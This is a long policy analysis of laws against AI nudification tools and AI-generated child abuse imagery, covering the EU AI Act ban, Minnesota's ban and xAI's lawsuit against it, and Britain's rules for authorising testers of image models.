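National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. The Commission is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

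The AI Office would probably enforce the ban against ChatGPT's image generator, and the Commission would probably enforce it against Grok on X. National authorities would usually handle nudifier sites built on another company's open model. These small sites are the most obvious targets of the ban, so much of its effect depends on enforcement by the member states.

Many member states weren't ready to enforce the AI Act when Parliament voted in June. Soares reported that only eight had designated an authority, and that even those authorities had limited powers until their countries passed further laws. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said it had the skills to enforce the Act but not yet the legal power. She named Italy and Denmark among the few countries that had passed the necessary laws. Germany has since made its Federal Network Agency responsible for enforcement,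 and the agency received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver.

The AI Office can request information, carry out inspections, make a company's promises binding, impose fines and order a system off the market. If a national authority asks the Office to act, the Office has four months to say whether it will. For AI on a very large platform, the starting point is the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act already requires.

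Officials can use information from an investigation under one of these two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Without that agreement, the Commission can't use evidence from its existing case against X to punish Grok's provider under the new ban, and may have to request the same documents again.

People can also complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The AI Office has an online complaint form for systems it supervises. A complaint may be more realistic than a lawsuit for a victim who doesn't know who runs the website.

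### The first days

The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before the guidelines were final. The final guidelines won't bind the courts, which can interpret the regulation differently.

No case under the new ban is publicly known so far. On the ban's first day, the European Commission instead sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they assess the risk from nudifiers and what they do to keep these apps from spreading. The requests don't establish that any company broke the law, but they put pressure on businesses that regulators can easily find.

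That pressure matters because many nudifiers operate anonymously or outside the EU. The ban applies to them if they serve people in the EU, but a foreign owner can ignore a fine. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular sites remained accessible. It is too early to judge the ban's effect.

Some parts of the sexual deepfake business fall outside the ban. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar content. They found sexualised fakes of eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which place links to AI generation tools beside a person's name, biography or portrait.

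A gateway page doesn't generate anything, so its owner isn't supplying an AI system. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want to make app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars responsible for checking whom they serve. Such checks could be more effective than a fine against anonymous nudifiers.

### Free expression and overblocking

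In recital 14, the European Union's lawmakers accept that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but argue that protecting other people's dignity, privacy and safety justifies this. They also call the bans closely tailored, because the rule on intimate imagery covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and exempts consensual images and edits that don't make a picture more explicit. Providers of general-purpose systems need only reasonable and adequate safeguards.

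The ban is narrowly tailored, but companies may block more than it forbids. A filter can't detect consent, so the easiest way to comply is to refuse all realistic nudity, including images of invented people and consensual pictures, which the ban doesn't cover.

Alexandersson expects this kind of overblocking because companies would rather refuse too much than risk very large fines. The ban does give them that incentive, since a company can be fined for missing abuse but not for refusing lawful requests. Overblocking will affect artists and adult performers more than most users.

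He also worries that governments could later extend the same controls to other content, and that users may move to less restricted models from anonymous foreign developers. Future laws could copy this one, but each extension would need its own justification. The second concern is more immediate because less restricted models already exist. That is a reason not to expect too much from the ban, though the inconvenience of switching will still deter some people.

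His broadest objection is that the EU now regulates a technology's ability to create content as well as the spread of that content. Recital 12 partly addresses this because it leaves developers free to build the capability but restricts how they supply it. For intimate images, rules that apply only once someone shares them often come too late.

### Would a number be better?

Seck and Maier complained that the March drafts lacked detail on what would count as sufficient. The final text is somewhat better because it lists measures and refers to the state of the art. But it still doesn't give developers an acceptable failure rate, and victims can't know in advance whether a particular service is illegal.

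A fixed number would be clearer but easy to manipulate. If the law allowed filters to fail on 2 percent of test prompts, a company could choose prompts that its filters handled well. The company might also have no legal reason to improve once it reached the target.

The larger problem is that outsiders can't easily check whether a company's safeguards meet the standard. Seck and Maier proposed requiring developers to explain how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, in enough detail for independent experts to test the claims. Article 5 doesn't require this. In its final guidelines, the Commission could still recommend common tests that cover repeated attempts, known tricks for getting around safeguards and, for open models, a set amount of fine-tuning. Regulators could then compare results, and developers would have a clearer idea of what evidence to collect before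 release.

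## Minnesota's ban and xAI's challenge to it

Minnesota's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify pictures of identifiable people. It makes no allowance for good safeguards, whereas the EU ban lets a general-purpose image generator stay legal if its safeguards are good enough.

xAI sued a few days before that date. On 2 October a federal appeals court suspended enforcement while it considers the company's appeal. No court has decided whether the law violates the right to free speech.

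### What the law forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating a picture or video so that it shows an intimate part not shown in an original, unaltered picture of an identifiable person. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the identifiable person.

The law also forbids owners from nudifying pictures for users and anyone from advertising such a service. On its face, the advertising rule covers people who earn commissions by referring customers to nudifiers.

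"Intimate part" covers more than most people would call nudity. The term comes from an older Minnesota statute, which defines it to include the inner thigh and the breast, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office writes in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the ban applies when software takes an image of a fully dressed person and shows them in a Speedo. On that reading, the ban would also cover many bikini pictures like those Grok made in January, which the EU ban leaves out.

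The law applies even if the person depicted consents, so a service's owner breaks it by providing a woman with a realistic nude of herself that she requested. The law doesn't mention age, so it protects both identifiable children and adults, but it doesn't cover invented people. It is less clear whether the law applies when a user types a celebrity's name without uploading a photo, because the definition compares the result with an "original unaltered image", which the user hasn't supplied.

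The law exempts services that require users to make substantial use of their own technological or artistic skill and judgment to nudify a picture. A company that sells a conventional photo editor therefore doesn't break the law when a skilled user fakes a nude by hand. But many editors now include AI tools, and their makers would have to keep those tools from nudifying pictures automatically.

The exemption may not help publishers of open-weight models much. Installing a model takes some skill, but the definition concerns skill in shaping the picture, and an installed model can make a picture from a short prompt. A publisher could argue that it doesn't control copies on other people's computers. But the law also applies to owners and mentions downloads, so a court might hold the publisher responsible for continuing to offer the file. The publisher has a better case if users must fine-tune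 the model first, at least until somebody shares a version that is already fine-tuned.

### What a missed request could cost

The person in the picture can sue the company for up to three times their actual damages, including for mental anguish, as well as punitive damages and legal fees. They don't have to find the user who made the picture, which helps because more than half of victims don't know who did it, according to testimony that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites.

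The attorney general can also seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use". The law sets no overall limit, and the penalty for a single use could exceed the largest fine a small nudifier would face under the EU ban. It would still be hard to collect the money from an anonymous owner abroad.

The statute contains no defence for a company that took reasonable precautions, didn't know about a picture or deleted it immediately. The word "allow" leaves room for a company to argue that it doesn't allow what it tries to block, but the state doesn't adopt that reading in its brief. When xAI objected that the law imposes strict liability, which is liability without proof of knowledge or fault, the state replied that xAI could identify illegal uses of Grok and had failed to stop them.

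Take the earlier example of a service that receives 1,000 abusive requests and misses 2 percent of them. If all 20 resulting pictures meet the law's definition, the maximum penalty is

20 × $500,000 = $10 million.

If the company reduces its failure rate to 0.5 percent, the maximum total penalty falls to $2.5 million, but the company is still liable for whatever its filters miss. A court could penalize a careful company much less than the maximum of $500,000 per violation, but the law doesn't require the court to consider safeguards.

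The penalty also encourages overblocking. In the earlier example of a stricter filter, the company refused 2,997 more lawful requests for each additional abusive picture it stopped. If every missed picture cost $500,000, the stricter filter would pay for itself as long as each wrongful refusal cost the company less than

$500,000 / 2,997 = about $167.

A refusal rarely costs a company that much. If the state penalised only one missed picture in 100, the break-even point would be about $1.67, and the company might hesitate to refuse. How much lawful material companies block therefore depends partly on how often they expect Minnesota to enforce the law.

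xAI did change Grok. It disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and reported an increase of more than 10 percent in moderation of their image-editing prompts, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. xAI had already banned nudifying real people, so the increase needs some explanation. Grok may previously have let through requests that broke xAI's own rules, or the new filters may be stopping requests that those rules permit. Both are probably true to some extent, and the figure doesn't separate them.

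### From the first hearing to the appeals court

Three women testified about the bill before a House committee in February 2026. The same man, whom they had all known and trusted, had made sexual fakes of them. One, Jessica Guistolise, said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and targeted more than 80 other women. Megan Hurley said she had missed two months of work and gone into debt while helping to identify and notify the other women.

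The House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate passed it 65 to 0, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May.

xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July. Two days later it asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have kept the law from taking effect against the company. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) reasoned in its order that xAI had waited nearly three months after the signing, which suggested that the harm was not immediate.

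The state compared xAI's timing unfavorably with that of the opponents of Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect on the same day as the law xAI challenged. Walz signed the prediction-market ban almost three weeks after the other law, but its opponents had filed all their lawsuits by 3 June and received a decision before August.

xAI also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement against it for the rest of the lawsuit. Courts consider four factors in such cases: the company's chance of winning, whether it would suffer irreparable harm, the harm to the other side, and the public interest. Frank refused on 4 September, finding that the last two weighed "steeply" in the state's favour, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He wrote that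 xAI would have sued sooner if it had genuinely feared irreparable harm.

The changes to Grok also weakened xAI's request, because a company that has switched off the feature is less likely to face penalties. Companies that sue must therefore either comply in the meantime, which undermines their claim to need urgent help, or risk penalties of $500,000 a picture. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), written after the July order, found it odd that the judge saw no immediate harm when the potential liability was so large. It also noted that challengers often sue shortly before a law takes effect.

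The September ruling didn't discuss xAI's chance of winning, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day. *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (Miller, 2026) reported that Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal.

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and several neighbouring states, granted that suspension on 2 October. Reuters reports in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) that xAI had disputed the finding of delay and said its tool had "rigorous protections" against such pictures. The court's one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). No later ruling is publicly known as of early December.

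Judges normally consider the chance of success before they suspend a law, so the order may mean that they took xAI's free-speech argument seriously. Or they may just have disagreed with Frank about the delay or the harm. Earlier in 2026 the same court had overturned an injunction in another free-speech case because the plaintiffs hadn't shown irreparable harm, so xAI couldn't count on winning just by raising a free-speech claim.

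The order may not pause the whole ban in practice, although news reports describe it that way. xAI had asked the district court to stop enforcement only against itself. Ellison is also the only defendant, so an order against him might not prevent victims from bringing their own lawsuits.

The courts still have to decide:

- whether xAI can defend its users' free-speech rights as well as its own
- whether offering an image generator is speech at all
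- how strict a constitutional test the law must pass
- whether the law covers too many lawful pictures

The state has asked Frank to dismiss the case, but he put that request on hold on 1 September.

### Does the law regulate speech or a tool?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects pictures as well as words. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, which means the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive effective means. They apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that restricts speech only incidentally. The state's interest must still be substantial, but the law may burden somewhat more speech than the least restrictive alternative would.

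xAI argues for strict scrutiny because the ban depends on what a picture shows. It accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in keeping people from spreading fake nudes without consent, so the dispute is mainly about how the state pursues that interest.

The state first replies that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because users write the prompts and xAI supplies the tool. The state also says xAI should not be able to argue on its users' behalf, since xAI says it bans the same pictures the law forbids and has sued people for making them. This last point is somewhat unfair to xAI. Its rules forbid nudifying real people without consent, but the law also covers users who want pictures of themselves, so xAI has a real disagreement with the state on behalf of those users.

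The state also argues that the ban regulates conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain function. It quotes a 2024 appeals court ruling on software for breaking copyright locks. The court compared selling such software to selling lock picks for burgling a bookshop, which doesn't become speech just because the burglar wants to read.

The comparison is imperfect because a lock pick opens any door it fits, while an image generator can use the same function to change a jacket's colour or remove the jacket. To decide whether xAI has broken the law, a court has to check which body parts the finished picture shows, so the ban looks much like a rule about content. The state's better argument is that courts sometimes treat a law as content-neutral when its purpose is to prevent a harm unrelated to any message, even if officials have to look at the content to apply it.

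The state says the ban would survive strict scrutiny anyway because it is a targeted block on one function that xAI admits it can switch off. Law professor Jeff Kosseff, speaking on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), thought Minnesota probably had a stronger case than California had for its election deepfake law, which a court had largely blocked. In his view, intimate images are much easier to regulate than the political speech California had restricted.

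### The lawful pictures it may cover

xAI challenges the whole law, not one particular penalty. To win on free-speech grounds, it must therefore show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. The state points out that xAI has given no figures on how often people use Grok for lawful pictures that the ban would forbid. xAI has, however, published large numbers of account suspensions and abuse reports, which help the state show how many legitimate applications there are.

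The US Justice Department supported xAI's criticism of the law in a statement to the court on 18 August but took no position on the injunction. It suggested that the law could cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the court that the law has no exception for consent, art or parody. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," he said, according to The Next Web.

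The state responds to the parody objection by arguing that the law covers only pictures realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe the body part is real, and that nobody believes a parody. This is only a partial answer, because the test is whether viewers would believe the body part belongs to the person, even if they don't believe the scene. A picture of a shirtless politician wrestling a bear may be obvious satire and still show a convincing chest. The state also suggests that satirists could make such pictures by hand in Photoshop, but that is little help to those who lack the skill.

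On consent, the state says that adults who want nude pictures of themselves can take them. This works for most couples but not for someone who wants to see a body they don't have yet, such as a patient who wants a realistic preview when considering breast reconstruction. The lawmakers behind the EU ban expressly mention medical simulation as a possible lawful use. Minnesota's law would allow it only if using the software required enough skill from the doctor.

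These examples probably account for a small share of what people do with nudification tools. They matter legally because the legislature could have excluded them. Techdirt argues that the Minnesota Supreme Court had already shown the legislature how to write a narrower law. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the court treated intimate images shared without consent as protected speech, but upheld a law against sharing them because it was narrow enough to pass strict scrutiny. The state cites the same case to argue that such images have no constitutional protection. If Techdirt's account is right, the case helps the state less, because the new law would have to be as carefully limited as the old one.

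The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, which campaigns for free speech, supported an earlier version of the bill but opposed the final law, saying the law failed to balance free speech with remedies for victims.

Dunn told the court that the state could fix the problem by focusing on consent and distribution, or by protecting platforms that act in good faith. A consent exception would exempt many lawful pictures from the ban, but services would again have to verify consent. A good-faith exception would bring the law closer to the EU's test of reasonable safeguards and create the same uncertainty about how good the safeguards must be.

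### Would punishing publication be enough?

Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why a less restrictive law wouldn't work as well. xAI points to Minnesota's existing deepfake law and to the federal Take It Down Act of 2025. The Justice Department also cited the federal act, which is narrower in several ways:

| | Minnesota's ban | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it targets | Letting a user nudify a picture, or doing it for them | Sharing intimate images, or threatening to |
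| Knowledge | No requirement in the text | The person must act knowingly |
| Adult's consent | Makes no difference | The offence applies only without consent |
| Matters of public concern | No exception | Exempt |
| What a platform must do | Keep users from nudifying pictures | Remove images within 48 hours of a valid request |

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against platforms that don't remove images. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove copies, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*.

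The state argues that these alternatives come too late because the image harms the person in it as soon as the software makes it, even if only the user ever sees it. It compares them to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

This is persuasive about what removal can achieve. The Take It Down Act was already in force when Grok posted millions of sexualised pictures. But platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal process, so the events of January weren't a fair test of the 48-hour rule. The claim that making such a picture is itself harmful is harder to assess legally. Many people would feel violated to learn that a colleague had a realistic fake nude of them, but *Casillas* concerned sharing, and a court might accept less regulation of a picture that nobody has shared.

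The Justice Department's other objection is political. It warned that separate state rules could slow the AI industry and cited the Trump administration's wish for a single national standard instead of "50 discordant state ones". That is an argument for Congress to pass a law, but it doesn't show that Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment.

### Pictures of children who don't exist

Minnesota's law mostly avoids a constitutional problem that a broader duty to prevent CSAM would face. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that sexual images of real children have no First Amendment protection, because making them harms the children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show children, because producing them involved no child.

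Minnesota's ban applies only to images of identifiable people, so it doesn't cover the invented children at issue in *Ashcroft*. A law that made developers prevent every realistic sexual picture of a child, real or invented, would have to deal with that ruling. Legislatures can still ban obscene pictures, and the federal obscenity law covers minors who don't exist.

Two lower courts have applied these rules to AI-generated images. Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, of using an image model to make thousands of obscene pictures of fictional children and of sending some to a minor. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected the possession of obscene material at home. The judge let the production and distribution charges stand.

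In January 2026 a federal judge in Florida followed the same reasoning in *United States v. Yener* but reached a different result. The defendant had such pictures on a phone he carried to a diner, and others were in a storage unit. The judge held that the protection depends on the privacy of the home and doesn't cover a phone taken outside it.

Neither case involved a developer, and neither decision binds other courts. But the *Anderegg* ruling is somewhat encouraging for lawmakers who want to regulate image generators, because the judge protected keeping the pictures at home but not making them. Either way, developers can block all such pictures voluntarily, since the First Amendment limits the government, not private companies.

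### Who creates the picture?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for content that others provided, but not for content that the services helped create. Minnesota's law leaves this protection unchanged, as Davis and Pampuch (2026) explain in *Nudification technology*, a summary for the state House.

A social network that displayed someone else's advertisement for a nudifier might therefore have a defence, despite the ban on advertising. An image generator has a weaker defence because, although the user supplies a photo and a short instruction, the model produces the new body, which is the part that makes the picture illegal.

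The state's free-speech argument could complicate this. The state argues that xAI isn't speaking, because users create the pictures and Grok only facilitates them. It quotes *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which an appeals court described website features as "tools meant to facilitate the communication and content of others". *Dyroff* was a Section 230 case, and the website won. If a court accepts the state's description, xAI could repeat it the next time a victim sues. Conversely, the more xAI presents the pictures as its own expression, the harder it becomes to say that somebody else provided them.

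xAI's lawsuit relies only on the First Amendment, so the Eighth Circuit may never reach this question. A victim's lawsuit against a nudifier or a chatbot company is more likely to force a court to answer it.

### Bans based on intent

Texas has a narrower ban, which covers AI systems built with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse imagery. The state also makes it a felony to use a picture of a child with the intent to train AI to produce CSAM. The National Association of Attorneys General describes Texas as the first state to expressly regulate training data in this way. Wyoming makes it a crime to develop AI systems designed specifically to make CSAM.

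Laws like these are much easier to defend under the First Amendment. They don't prohibit images like the shirtless politician or the surgeon's preview, and they pose little legal risk to an open-weight developer that publishes a model for ordinary purposes.

Their weakness is that few companies will admit to a forbidden purpose. A "sole intent" test is particularly generous to developers, who can defeat it by showing one other genuine purpose. A service that makes only abuse material would struggle to do that. But even if Texas's ban had covered every sexualised picture Grok made in January, xAI could have answered that it had built Grok to do many other things.

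## Britain's law on testing models for child abuse imagery

Developers usually test a safeguard by trying to get past it. If a British developer tries this with child sexual abuse material and succeeds, it has made an illegal image. A regulator could order companies to prevent such images, but it couldn't easily ask them to prove that their safeguards work.

In April 2026 Parliament passed an Act that gave ministers the power to authorise people testing AI models to make child abuse images without breaking the law. The Act also created offences for AI tools made to produce abuse images or fake nudes. But companies don't have to test their models, and the authorisation scheme isn't running yet.

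### When a successful test is a crime

According to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the law blocks companies from testing whether their models can produce CSAM, or exposes them to significant legal risk if they try. Developers therefore can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

England and Wales also criminalise making a fake nude of an adult without consent, but a developer can fairly easily test its filters without breaking that law by using photos of adult employees who agree to it. This doesn't work for images of children, because nobody can give that consent on a child's behalf.

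This makes a duty to prevent CSAM hard to enforce fairly, because a company with excellent safeguards and a company that has never checked can both truthfully say they have found no failures.

### The power to authorise testers

The government's Crime and Policing Bill already included a narrow power to authorise tests of tools suspected of producing CSAM. On 12 November 2025 the government proposed a broader one. Its press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) said the power would also cover tests for grooming advice, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

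The bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Testers may investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology, such as a suspicious model found online, to create prohibited material. They may also test whether people could use a technology, such as an ordinary image generator, to create it.

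The Act doesn't list who can become a tester. Under it, regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and require testers to pay fees to recover the government's costs. The regulations can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then choose individual testers and set their conditions without another vote. The Home Office argued that the conditions would be technical and might need to change quickly. That argument is reasonable, but the arrangement leaves important matters out of the Act, such as how many images testers may make, how soon they must delete them and whether they must publish the results. The government has promised a group of experts to help design protections against leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing.

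Section 111 took effect on 29 June 2026 under section 255 of the Act, but it only gave ministers the power to make regulations. No such regulations are publicly known as of early December, so developers can't yet rely on the defence.

Even when the scheme is running, section 111 won't require developers to apply for authorisation, test a model or delay releasing one that fails.

### Two new offences for tools

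The Act also punishes people who make or supply certain tools:

| | Child abuse image generators | Nudification tools |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
| Connection to the forbidden images | Someone made or adapted the tool "for use for creating" them | A reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use |
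| Defence for good safeguards | None | The defendant took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum prison sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | No start date set as of August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 in England and Wales |
| Can section 111 protect testers? | Yes | Not at present |

Both offences cover online services as well as programs and files, so a website operator can't escape liability by keeping the model on its own servers. Company directors and managers who consent to the offence also commit it.

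A sharing site doesn't commit either offence by hosting a user's upload, as long as it doesn't know what the file is and removes it promptly once it finds out. Sites therefore have good reason to act on reports but less reason to look for these tools themselves.

The offence for image generators targets people who fine-tune models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models made to depict 128 named victims of abuse. In the factsheet, the government also promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Courts will interpret the Act rather than the factsheet, but the wording of the offence supports that promise for developers of general-purpose models.

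### Purpose or performance

Suppose two models each produce an abuse image in one of every 100 attempts. An offender fine-tuned the first to produce such images, while a company built the second for illustration and gave it weak filters. The offence covers the offender but probably not the company, even though the company's model may have far more users.

The two approaches also need different evidence. To prove purpose, the police can look at the pictures someone used to fine-tune the model, its file name or how its maker advertised it. They don't need to know how often the model produces abuse images. A duty on general-purpose models depends on how well the safeguards work, which is hard to establish without testing.

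The nudification offence in section 99 of the Act lies somewhere between these approaches. The government tabled it as an amendment on 23 February 2026 (Home Office and Ministry of Justice, 2026), soon after the scandal over Grok. A court considers how a reasonable person would see the tool, so a nudifier's owner can't escape liability by claiming another purpose. If the tool falls within the offence, its owner must prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use, and a tick-box would be poor evidence of that.

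It is less clear when the offence would cover a general-purpose chatbot. A reasonable person probably wouldn't conclude that a company supplies a chatbot for making fake nudes just because some users make them with it. But the court must consider all the circumstances, and a prosecutor would have a stronger case if the company had advertised the feature or left it on for weeks while users publicly used it to undress strangers in images.

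### A gap for testers who fine-tune

Section 112 lists the offences for which ministers can give testers a defence. The list includes the offence for child abuse image generators but not the one for nudification tools. The government proposed the original list three months before it proposed the nudification offence, so the omission may be an oversight.

This could matter for tests of open-weight models. To find out whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning, a tester has to try fine-tuning the model to produce the forbidden content. If that content is fake nudes of real adults, the tester may have adapted a nudification tool.

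The tester could argue that the work was meant to prevent crime, which is a separate defence under the Act. They could also argue that they took all reasonable steps to prevent abuse, for instance by keeping the altered model offline. The tester would have to prove either defence in court. Ministers can add the offence to the list through regulations, which would give careful testers more certainty.

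### Testing without making abuse images

Developers can already collect some evidence without generating CSAM. For example, they can test with a harmless stand-in, like the child wearing glasses in the filtering experiment. But the stand-in may not closely match the harmful combination, and it can't test a filter designed to recognise abuse, because such a filter isn't meant to block a picture of a child in glasses.

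Developers can also test the component abilities separately, by checking whether the model can draw ordinary pictures of children and lawful sexual pictures of invented adults. If it can't draw one of these, it probably can't combine them until somebody fine-tunes it. If it can draw both, the developer knows there is a risk but not how large it is. Multiplying the two success rates would give a poor estimate of how often the model would produce abuse images, since the developer may have trained it to refuse that combination.

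A third option is to disconnect the image generator and test only the model or filter that decides whether to refuse requests. If it refuses 990 of 1,000 abusive requests, the developer knows that the other 10 would have reached the generator, but not how many of those would have produced an abuse image or whether the output filter would have caught the images.

Finally, software can generate each image, classify it and delete it immediately, which reduces the risk of leaks and spares testers from looking at the images. But making the image can itself be a crime, even if it is deleted immediately, so testers using this method need a legal defence like Britain's.

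Deletion also makes the results harder to check. Let *r* be the true share of pictures that are forbidden, *s* the share of forbidden pictures that the classifier recognises, and *f* the share of innocent pictures that it wrongly flags. The share it flags is then

*m* = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*.

Suppose that one picture in 1,000 is forbidden, and that the classifier recognises 90 percent of forbidden pictures and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will flag about 1.09 percent of all pictures, roughly eleven times the true rate. A tester who knows *s* and *f* can correct for this:

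*r* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

But the correction is sensitive to small mistakes. If the tester believes *f* is 0.9 percent when it is really 1 percent, the estimate of *r* will be about twice the true value. Normally, someone could find the mistake by looking at a sample of the flagged pictures, but the software has already deleted them.

### No results yet

No developer, charity or government body is known to have published results from an authorised British test in 2026. This is unsurprising while the regulations are missing, but it means there is no evidence yet on whether the law makes models safer.

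The Internet Watch Foundation's figures measure how much AI-generated child abuse material its analysts found. According to the notes to the government's press release, the number of images and videos fell from 6,459 in the first ten months of 2024 to 5,560 in the same period of 2025, while the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. These counts don't show which models people used or which safeguards failed.

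OpenAI has published detailed results for its sexual content filters and its CSAM classifier, but not for how often its generators would produce new CSAM. An authorised test could measure that rate. For the result to be useful to outsiders, the testers would also have to report how many attempts they made, whether they could reword their prompts and retry, and whether they tested the model with its filters on.

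### Should testing be compulsory?

The children's charity NSPCC called for testing to be mandatory when the government announced its plan, according to BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Baroness Kidron then tried to add a duty to the bill in the House of Lords. Her Amendment 209, set out in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, would have required providers of online services, including generative AI, to assess how likely people were to use their service to create abuse images. Companies covered by the Online Safety Act would have had two working days to report any risk to Ofcom.

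Kidron described the government's scheme as "permission, not obligation", according to Westminster Brief's account of the March debate in *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). She wanted companies to reduce any risk within 14 days and the National Crime Agency to oversee those outside the Online Safety Act. To show the urgency, she cited research in 11 countries, in which at least 1.2 million children said someone had manipulated their images into sexual ones in the past year. This is strong evidence of harm, but it doesn't show how much of that harm compulsory assessments would prevent.

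One supporter added that a legal duty would help parents sue companies for damages. Another, Lord Russell, objected that tools designed mainly for abuse were only the "tip of the iceberg".

A voluntary scheme is also likely to attract careful developers rather than careless ones, because companies that stay out avoid paying the fees and creating a record of their own failures. Compulsory testing would remove that advantage, at least among companies that British regulators can reach.

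Lord Hanson, the minister responsible for the bill, had argued that Kidron's earlier proposal would put "unmanageable and unnecessary operational burdens" on Ofcom and the National Crime Agency, duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty. Lord Clement-Jones replied that the Online Safety Act predated generative AI and that protecting children was the authorities' main duty, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

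Lord Davies, speaking for the Conservatives, supported the aim but doubted that companies should assess themselves. He asked what standard they would have to meet, how self-assessment would work for companies of very different sizes, and what would happen if an assessment was superficial. These are good objections to a vague duty. A regulator could answer most of them with a common test and independent testers, but both would need funding.

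Passing a test could also give people false confidence. If a tester makes 3,000 attempts to generate abusive images and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, 100,000 abusive requests would produce about 100 images. The result applies only to the version tested, so it is weak evidence of how an open-weight model will behave after fine-tuning.

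The risk of leaks depends partly on the purpose of the test. Testers who only want to know whether a model can produce an abuse image can stop after the first one. Measuring a failure rate takes many more attempts. If a hosted model with its filters on produces an illegal image in 2 percent of attempts, 3,000 attempts would produce about 60. An unfiltered model that does so in 70 percent of attempts would produce 2,100. A testing rule could reasonably allow tests that stop at the first image and cap the number of images produced in tests that measure a failure rate.

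### A possible duty through the Online Safety Act

Amendment 209 isn't in the final Act. In the March debate, Hanson asked Kidron to withdraw it and consider a government amendment that would bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act. Kidron replied that officials had told her the government's policy covered only chatbots.

The government now plans broader rules. On 8 December 2026 it opened a consultation on how to use its new power, which covers image, video and audio generators as well as chatbots. According to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), companies would have to assess how likely their AI services are to generate illegal material and reduce that likelihood. Ofcom could fine companies that failed to do so. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

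This would come close to what Kidron wanted, although a duty to assess risk doesn't necessarily require testing. It is also unclear how the duty would apply to a developer that only publishes a model's weights, because the Online Safety Act regulates services.

If the duty takes effect before the testing defence is ready, companies will have to assess a risk they can't legally measure. They will probably submit reports based on stand-ins and refusal tests, and Ofcom will have trouble telling good safeguards from untested ones.

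### Testers in the United States

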